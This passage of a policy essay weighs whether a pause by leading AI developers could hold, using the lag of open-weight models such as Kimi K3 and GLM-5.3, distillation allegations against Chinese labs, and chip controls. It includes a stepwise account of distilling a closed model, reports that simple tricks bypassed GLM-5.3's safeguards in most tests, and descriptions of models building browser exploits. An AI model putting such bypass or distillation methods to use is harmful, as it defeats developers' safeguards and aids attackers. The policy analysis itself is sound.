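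Doubleword's *Prediction* gives good reason not to extrapolate from one index. Extending the trend on the headline index put open models' lag at zero on 3 December 2026, but the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the entire period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag in most other areas had grown moderately. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

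A more basic problem with using any of these numbers to predict how long a pause would last is that they measure how long open developers took to match earlier models. Nobody knows how long they will take to match the best current model until they do it. AISI makes this point about its own estimate. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and a lag of 4 to 7 months behind their predecessors didn't show how soon open models would repeat those jumps.

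### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi K2

DeepSeek published V3, a mixture-of-experts model, in late December 2024. Many of its parameters form separate groups called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so it is much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests. On Artificial Analysis's index, it matched Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older. No other release in *How far behind is open-source AI?* has a wider gap.

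Less than four weeks later DeepSeek published R1, made by training V3 to reason at length before answering. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, which matches the time since OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model of this kind, on 12 September 2024. A lag can evidently halve within a month if an open developer picks up a new technique early. Lambert credits DeepSeek with switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. By the measure in *How far behind are open models?*, the lag was smallest around R1 and has grown since.

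R1 also made DeepSeek famous for training models cheaply, because of a figure of about $6 million that was actually for V3. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. The number is believable. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Over the reported chip-hours, that is about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, well within what an H800 can do.

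But the figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Because it is based on a rental price, it also excludes the cost of buying the 2,048 chips, about $60 million at $30,000 each, and the salaries of skilled staff. Many commentators compared $6 million with rivals' entire budgets, much as the "no moat" memo had compared the cost of fine-tuning with the cost of a whole model. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, which excludes the cost of training V3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at 30 times lower cost, but that is roughly the ratio of the prices users paid. A developer can therefore train a strong model with a few million dollars' worth of chip time if it already has the chips and the staff and has already worked through many failed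 experiments.

Alibaba's Qwen series ranges from models that run on a laptop to ones that need a data centre. In July 2025 Alibaba published an improved Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, but that September it kept Qwen3-Max, a model of about a trillion parameters, closed. According to Lambert, Alibaba had usually sold its largest models only through its cloud business, but the weekend after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it promised to release the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The lag therefore depends on what companies choose to publish as well as what they can build.

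Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them at a time. A reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, followed on 6 November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones.

Epoch AI has estimated how much computation went into several of these models.

| Model | Released | Training computation, in 10^24 operations | ECI score |
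|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | July 2025 | 4.8 | 146 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |

All three open models are far stronger than GPT-4, and each took less than a quarter of its computation.

This is a problem for the letter of March 2023, whose limit the Future of Life Institute had proposed to define by training computation. Under that definition, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot could have trained all three models during a pause without breaking its terms. PauseAI's limit of 10^25 operations would also have allowed the models, but its separate rule against models likely to be more capable than GPT-4 would have barred them. An open developer may therefore be able to overtake the paused leaders without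 breaking any rules, unless the authority in charge keeps lowering the computation limit as training methods improve.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and, according to Forkast, released the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, of which it uses 16 at a time. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 can take in a million tokens at once. Moonshot said a new design and better training recipes had made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into ability.

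In its first results, K3 appeared to match the leading models. It came second on an index from the testing company Vals AI and third on one from Artificial Analysis. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on Arena, a site that ranks models, where K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3, Fable 5 37 days before, and GPT-5.6 Sol only 7 days before. Taken at face value, these results would put the lag at a few weeks.

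Arena's rankings, however, come from people choosing between two models' answers, and people judging this way had also overrated the imitation models of 2023. By Raschka's matching, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, counting from the release of GPT-5.5. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* places K3 just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on many benchmarks.

The best evidence against parity comes from a joint test of K3's hacking ability by AISI and CAISI, published on 23 July. One part, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most serious way to exploit such a flaw is to run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models did this with 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 with none. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3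 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

The institutes called these results preliminary, and their overall score for K3's hacking rests on ExploitBench alone. But the gap is too large to be due to chance. K3 also clearly overtook GLM-5.2, which was the best open model at hacking a month earlier and stopped at step 11 on average. Lambert's figure of 3 to 5 months seems about right for K3 in general, but K3 was probably further behind at hacking.

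### The position in late 2026

K3.1 Pro came closer to the leaders in October, scoring 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Willison wrote that no open or soon-to-be-open model had ever scored this highly against the frontier. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot made the model by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

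Anthropic's Fable 5.2 soon moved the frontier again. On the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka uses to compare models over time, Fable 5.2 had 368 points on 3 December and K3.1 Pro had 337. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, had 323, a score a closed model had first reached 177 days earlier. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag would be closer to six months than to three.

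The best open model for hacking in October was Z.AI's GLM-5.3. It scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of the ECI, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The lag is also partly deliberate. According to Maier, Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. A skilled user might be able to restore that ability. Z.AI, by contrast, trained GLM-5.3 for security work.

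### How long a lead would last

In this simple illustration, which is not a forecast, a pause lasts until open models catch up with the leaders. The leaders start L months ahead, measured in months of progress at their pre-pause speed. During the pause, they slow to a fraction s of that speed, while open developers advance at the full speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so it is gone after L/(1 − s) months.

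With a lag of 4 months, open models catch up after 4 months of a full stop (s = 0) or 8 months at half speed (s = 0.5). With a lag of 12 months, they catch up after 12 or 24 months.

Slowing to half speed lasts twice as long as a full stop but delays the frontier by the same amount. In the 8 months at half speed, the leaders make 4 months of progress instead of 8, so the frontier is 4 months behind schedule when open models catch up, as it would be after a full stop. However much the leaders slow down, they have delayed the frontier by exactly L months when open developers draw level. A smaller slowdown only takes longer to produce that delay. On these assumptions, L months is the longest delay the leaders can achieve without anyone else's cooperation.

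Open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, so the leading companies could have paused for the six months that the 2023 letter asked for and still been well ahead when they resumed. Critics who called that pause futile because of open models were wrong about the lag. By late 2026 they had a much better case. A six-month pause would then leave the leaders 3 months behind if the lag were 3 months, or roughly level with open models if it were the 6 to 7 months that Barry found for cybersecurity.

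The weakest assumption is that open developers would advance at the leaders' pre-pause pace without stronger models to learn from or distil. If they slowed too, the lead would last longer. Public scores also leave out the leaders' unreleased models, which would lengthen the lead further.

### What opponents and advocates make of a short lag

Opponents of a pause take a short lag to mean that pausing would achieve very little. Lambert comes close to this view, although he was writing about restrictions on open models, not a halt at the leading companies. He thinks open models will eventually cross every important threshold, "regardless of legality", and that heavy-handed rules would delay this only slightly while persuading people they no longer needed to prepare.

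Advocates of slowing down reply that if the lag is short, whatever the leaders build will be available to everyone within months. Their best example is GLM-5.3. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and let only trusted defenders use it. In June, Andrew Strait, an AISI official, said open models were perhaps five to seven months behind the frontier (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). In August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks to work on its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

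The two weeks didn't achieve much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but Epoch AI's own test supports their view of what GLM-5.3 can do. In that test, described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the model analyzed Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they repaired, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

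The same episode also weakens the opponents' argument that a delay is worthless because it is short. While Mythos Preview was available only to trusted defenders, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in a few months, according to Fasano and colleagues. AISI likewise regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Such a head start is worth less in biology, where defences take much longer.

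Lambert calls the lag "our natural buffer", and a more serious objection to a pause by the leaders alone follows from his argument. If the leaders stopped completely, abilities they already have would still reach the public L months later, and defenders would still get their head start. But once open developers passed the leaders, each new ability would appear first in a model that anyone can download, and defenders would get no head start. A pause that also bound the open developers would avoid this.

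Lambert himself has become a little less confident. In July he thought that even an open release of Claude Mythos would do relatively minor harm at the time. After a run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that the cyber risks of AI models had started to materialise.

### When a month is worth more

Converting a lag in months into a gap in ability requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. If the length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every D months, then a lag of L months means that the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the best open one can. Mozilla puts the doubling time at 5.5 months and the lag at 4.4 months, so the ratio is 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74. When the best open model can handle an eight-hour task, the best closed one can handle a task of about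 fourteen hours.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the doubling time at about 4 months instead. A lag of 4.4 months then gives a ratio of 2.1, which would rise to 2.8 with a doubling time of 3 months. If the doubling time shortens, open developers could therefore fall further behind in what their models can do, even if the lag stays at 4.4 months.

Mozilla also estimates that open models are doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, even without a pause. Few people expect that, and trends fitted to a small number of models rarely last that long.

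ECI scores suggest the opposite. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scored about 9 points higher than GPT-5 had eight and a half months earlier. Less than seven months later, in November, Fable 5.2 scored 174, about 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI sometimes recalculates its scores, but Bogaart and colleagues also say that Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend.

If the frontier is moving about twice as fast as it was a year before, leaders who halved their speed would only return to that earlier pace. Closing a four-month lag in four months would also require open developers to make about twice as much progress as it would have in 2025, with far fewer chips than the leaders used.

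## Whether open models would keep advancing if the leaders slowed

If the leading companies slowed down, open developers would catch up quickly only if they could maintain their own pace with fewer new models to learn from. American companies and officials have given some reason to doubt this by accusing Chinese developers, who make most of the strongest open models, of training those models on answers from American ones. If those answers account for much of China's progress, a slowdown in the United States would slow Chinese developers too, which would weaken the argument that their progress would make the slowdown pointless.

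### How progress reaches the followers

The most direct route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger model (the teacher). The teacher can be another company's closed model.

1. The developer gathers a large number of prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as finding bugs in a program.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get that.
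3. It throws out the bad answers. A program can check code and arithmetic, and a model can grade the rest.
4. It fine-tunes the student on the remaining answers. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make the teacher's actual choice more probable.

For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the student assigns to the next token. The sum would reach zero only if the student assigned probability 1 to every token the teacher wrote.

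The models that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 through this sort of copying learned its style but not its knowledge. Developers can also have the teacher model invent tasks or grade the student model's attempts, then use reinforcement learning to reward the better attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Chinese developers used Claude in all of these ways.

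Followers can also learn from the leaders without copying answers. They can read the leaders' papers, although the leading American companies now publish few details of how they train their models. They can also learn that something works without learning how it was done. OpenAI kept the training method behind o1-preview secret and hid the model's full reasoning, yet DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, about four months later. Knowing that long reasoning was worth the extra computation may have saved DeepSeek many failed experiments.

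Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they move. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google Brain and Meta before returning to Beijing, according to an article by Elly Rostoum for CEPA, a think tank. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, by contrast, earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University and reportedly deliberately hired researchers trained in China.

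Finally, followers can use the leaders' models as research tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and to study new model designs. It also alleges that another Chinese company, SenseTime, had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor the training runs.

Some of these routes would stay open during a slowdown. New papers and demonstrations would be delayed, but researchers could still change jobs, and trailing developers could still use the models already on sale to write code and to train their own models. They would run out of things to learn from those models only as their own models caught up.

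### Anthropic's allegations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic said it had identified them from network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases from evidence that other companies shared. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that it highly valued training on the newest model's outputs.

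Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators dated 10 June. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

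Anthropic published higher figures in September. The September count for Alibaba overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
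| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

These totals don't show how much the developers gained. If Alibaba trained on all 151 million of its exchanges, and the average answer had 2,000 tokens, that would be about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to replace pre-training but a very large amount for the later stages of training, where as few as 1,000 examples have sometimes been enough. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

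Anthropic sells a competing product and wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to stress how much its rivals copy. But the US government has made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese actors of copying American models. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies' view that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models.

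Some of the U.S. agencies' advisory on distillation doesn't fit the models' release dates. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies wrote that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and listed Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among its targets. But DeepSeek had published both models by January 2025, before any of those three came out. Of the targets listed, only versions of GPT-4 were available in time, so the rest could have contributed only to DeepSeek's later updates.

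The agencies also wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. That was enough time to affect the last stages of training, but hardly the pre-training of such a large model. Anthropic's own report that month includes only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, in which Z.AI tried to distill Fable and gave up. Moonshot may well have learned a lot from American models, but the dates make it unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5, the model it came closest to matching.

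### Denials and the defence that everyone does it

Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked for comment in June, and none of the six companies in the advisory responded in September. In July, however, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Commerce Ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. A Chinese embassy spokesman later called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

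*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. Tian called distillation a widely adopted way to compress models and attributed Anthropic's accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance.

Nobody in this dispute says distillation is wrong in itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that labs routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission.

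Whether a developer had permission to train on another model's answers matters for sanctions and lawsuits, but not for whether a pause would work, because the student model learns just as much either way. If distillation is as common as its defenders say, it is more likely that followers depend on the leaders.

### Slowing American models to slow everyone

*America First*, a blog post published in the days after Moonshot released K3's weights, argues that because of this dependence, the United States could slow AI by itself.

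1. China is the only other country with a serious AI industry, so only China could overtake.
2. Chinese developers rely heavily on American models that are available to the public.
3. If those models improved more slowly, Chinese models would too.

Therefore American companies could slow progress worldwide by coordinating among themselves, and would not need a treaty.

The post's author wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist before anyone needed them, but didn't favour an immediate slowdown. The author acknowledged that the evidence was mostly "a few interesting tweets". One was a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of how much various factors had contributed to K3.

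*America First* adds that the leaders might not have to slow their research. They could keep their lead by releasing new abilities to the public more slowly while continuing to train stronger models in private. Anthropic's experience gives this some support, since the company saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it has not made generally available. But this plan would do little to address many pause supporters' fears about what a company might build and run in private.

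Withholding one company's model isn't enough to stop open models from advancing, either. Z.AI had no public access to Mythos Preview, yet four months after Anthropic announced it, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could also build working exploits. Anthropic alleges that Z.AI had instead used the best model of another American company, whose safeguards it judged weaker. The leading American companies would therefore have to hold back together, because those that slowed most would gain nothing if one rival kept selling access to a strong model whose outputs others could train on.

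### Evidence of independent progress

*America First* also concedes that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that American labs now use, though it doesn't name any. A well-known example is group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek published in 2024 and later used to train R1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

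Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learns from the difference between its own right and wrong answers, so it doesn't need solutions from a stronger model.

DeepSeek first tried this on V3's base model without giving it any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. This is good evidence that a follower can make a large advance without training on a stronger model's answers, at least where a program can check the results. The evidence is imperfect because the base model's training data may have included ChatGPT's answers from web pages. For work that no program can check, such as a research report, a developer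 still needs people or a capable model to grade the output.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also surpassed most of the leading closed models in October through more reinforcement learning. A model trained only to imitate other models would be unlikely to do that, though it can combine the strengths of several models it imitates.

Chinese developers are also becoming less dependent on American hardware. In June 2026 the food delivery company Meituan launched LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. In *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, Gordon (2026) quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying this would have been inconceivable when the United States imposed its chip controls in October 2022. Gordon also reports that the shortage of powerful chips forced Chinese laboratories to get more out of weaker ones.

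LongCat is strong evidence that large models can be trained on Chinese chips, but much weaker evidence that Chinese developers can do without American models, since a model trained on Chinese chips can still learn from Claude's answers. One large training run also doesn't prove that China can supply all its laboratories with chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Anthropic argues that better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of chips, because the experiments needed to find those algorithms also require chips.

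The chip shortage could well keep Chinese developers from advancing as fast as the leaders did before a pause. But it is a separate problem from dependence on the leaders' models, and a pause wouldn't make it worse. If American companies stopped their training runs, they might need fewer new chips, which would leave more for anyone else who could get them.

Just Security concludes that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That seems right, but it could be true whether copying accounted for a little of the gains or most of them. Rostoum sees the success of both Moonshot and DeepSeek as proof of Chinese researchers' talent, but this doesn't settle the question either, because talented researchers also distil other developers' models.

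### How dependence would change the calculation

The simple calculation of how long a lead would last can also account for the followers' dependence on the leaders. As before, the leaders start L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their former speed. If a share d of the followers' progress slows with them and the rest continues unchanged, the followers' speed is (1 − d) + ds. The gap closes at the difference between the followers' speed and the leaders' speed, which is (1 − d)(1 − s), so the followers catch up after L/((1 − d)(1 − s)) months.

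If the lag is 4 months, the leaders slow to half speed, and half of the followers' progress depends on the leaders (d = 0.5), the followers catch up in 4/(0.5 × 0.5) = 16 months. That is twice as long as if their progress did not depend on the leaders. The results below, in months, are for other values of d with the same 4-month lag.

| Dependent share (d) | Leaders stop | Leaders at half speed |
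|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 80 |

The middle column also shows the longest the leaders can delay the frontier without anyone else's cooperation, however much they slow down. This maximum is L months without dependence and L/(1 − d) months with it. At d = 0.25, dependence adds little to the delay, but at d = 0.9 the leaders could delay the frontier by more than three years.

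The formula probably overstates the time to catch up, because it assumes that followers immediately lose the benefit of the leaders' work, when they would still have the existing American models to learn from. At the other extreme, followers might keep their full speed until they caught up and only then slow to 1 − d of it. With L = 4, s = 0.5 and d = 0.5, they would catch up after 8 months rather than 16. They would then move at half speed, the same as the leaders, and would not pull ahead.

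In this second version, dependence does little to stop open developers from matching the leaders, but it makes overtaking them much harder. Open developers can overtake only if 1 − d, the speed they can manage alone, is greater than s.

### Measuring the dependent share

Nobody has measured d well. *America First* calls for a similar measure, the proportion of each non-American release that derives from the public abilities of American models. That proportion would probably overstate d. A developer that used Claude for half of its training examples would not lose half its progress if Claude stopped improving, because it could hire people to write examples or use its own best model as the teacher.

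A better study would start with one base model and improve it twice on the same budget, once with the help of American models and once without. Testers would measure both versions on secret questions and convert each one's improvement into months of progress at the usual pace. If the first version improved by six months and the second by four, d would be about one third for that stage of training. An open developer could run this experiment, although it has little incentive to publish a high figure.

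Outsiders could try comparing how long open models take to match abilities that American companies sell to everyone with how long they take to match abilities those companies restrict. If the restricted abilities take much longer, distillation probably matters a great deal. Researchers would need to account for how hard each ability is to develop, and for similar models from other companies, which is the difficulty with Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Neither study would capture what followers learn from papers or from seeing that an idea works.

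Efforts to block distillation should lengthen the leaders' head start, but followers that learned to advance without distilling American models would be less affected by a later slowdown. L would rise and d would fall, so the delay that the leaders could achieve, L/(1 − d), might grow or shrink.

### Copying and overtaking

People who oppose a slowdown because China would overtake America often also say that China's progress comes from copying American models. *America First* points out that these claims seem to conflict, since a country that can only copy has nobody to copy once it catches up. Anthropic makes both claims in *2028*, which attributes China's closeness to the frontier to talent, evasion of chip controls and distillation, and warns that Chinese companies could catch up with and even overtake America.

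Dario Amodei's statement on open weights, which Anthropic published in late July, contains the best reply. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal or superior. To go further they would need enough powerful chips, which he wants to keep from them. On this view, distillation lets China get close cheaply, but overtaking depends on its chips and its own research, so it is consistent to fear both distillation and China taking the lead.

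This reply is sound, but it also supports the case for a slowdown. If followers can't catch up through distillation and lack the chips to catch up alone, American companies can slow down somewhat before losing their lead. How long they could keep it depends on how much they slow. Amodei's claim is about overtaking an America that keeps advancing, and overtaking one that has stopped takes far fewer chips. If followers on their own could manage only half the leaders' old speed, leaders who halved their speed could stay level or ahead indefinitely, but leaders who stopped would eventually fall behind.

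## Chinese open releases and the argument that others will not stop

If the leading American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would be the most likely to overtake them. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and all four answer to the Chinese government. The premise that no authority can bind every developer therefore depends mostly on the claim that the Chinese government couldn't or wouldn't stop these companies. American politicians have claimed or assumed this after each big Chinese release.

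### DeepSeek R1 and chip controls

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. A week later David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had held American companies back without anyone asking whether China would do the same. But the order had only required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and hadn't stopped anyone from training one. R1 was good evidence that the American lead was small, but it was poor evidence of what the United States would lose by slowing down.

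Dario Amodei of Anthropic used the same release in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* to argue for tighter limits on chip sales to China, which the United States had restricted since 2022.

1. Better methods and hardware keep cutting the cost of reaching a given level of ability, by his guess about fourfold a year.
2. Developers spend the savings on stronger models, so total spending rises anyway.
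3. AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything will therefore need millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027.
4. Smugglers can move tens of thousands of chips but not millions.

Well-enforced chip controls will largely decide whether China can keep up in AI. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. A million chips at the same price would cost about $20 billion, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thought purchases on that scale would be much harder to hide.

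Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) took the opposite view, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to get more out of fewer chips. Amodei had already argued that DeepSeek hadn't been much shorter of chips than its American rivals, so scarcity couldn't be the main reason for its ingenuity.

Nearly two years later, the dispute is still unresolved. Amodei had judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and most estimates in 2026 put the lag between 3 and 8 months, so the controls had not produced the wide lead he wanted. But the controls were never fully tested, because Chinese companies could reportedly train on restricted chips in data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3,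 which Nvidia's chief disputed. Chips were nevertheless in short supply. After K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them, Caixin Global reported.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting chips in overseas data centres (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China now needs a licence for its advanced chips. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,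 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers as under pressure from both the US government and American companies' measures against distillation.

Chip controls matter to the infeasibility argument mainly because they don't need Beijing's consent. They can't stop a Chinese company from training a model with the chips it has or from publishing the result, but they can limit how quickly it develops the next one.

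Amodei wanted that extra time partly for safety. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that people who warned that China would jump ahead if America slowed down were "absolutely correct". He proposed to widen the lead with chip controls and then use some of it for safety work. With a two-year lead, American companies might devote six months to making their systems safe, while the same share of a four-month lead would be only one month.

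### Kimi K3 and "our rules"

Sacks made his best-known version of the race argument on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he warned that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules" if Americans got bogged down in regulation. He was objecting to local bans on data centres and to a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

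Neither policy had slowed the American companies that Moonshot was trying to catch, and Moonshot got close to them while they were going as fast as they could. That makes a slowdown look riskier, because the American lead is small, but it doesn't show that approval rules would have put China ahead. Sacks also relied on K3's first place in a ranking of front-end coding, but K3 did much worse in government tests of hacking a week later.

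Sacks's argument has a second weakness. He said the rest of the world wouldn't follow America's rules, but nobody had asked it to. K3 is evidence about a rule that America adopts alone, but not about one it negotiates with China.

The race argument came back in September, when Amodei called for slowing frontier development. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argued that a country can win at AI by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open model on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan put both at risk. As evidence that China leads in open models, Leavy cited three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. Downloads measure influence, which matters to governments and to Alibaba's cloud business, but they don't measure how close China is to the frontier. American companies could also still publish their existing models during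 a halt to training stronger ones.

### American proposals to limit Chinese models

Other people in Washington thought K3 justified restrictions on Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), parts of the administration had sought restrictions four times in 2025, but officials who opposed regulation blocked every attempt. Some of those officials had since left, and K3 revived the idea.

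| Proposal | What it would do | Status by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List | Effectively cut off American access without a licence | Dropped in 2025, threatened again in July 2026 |
| Official security advisory | Discourage American companies from using the models | Dropped in 2025 |
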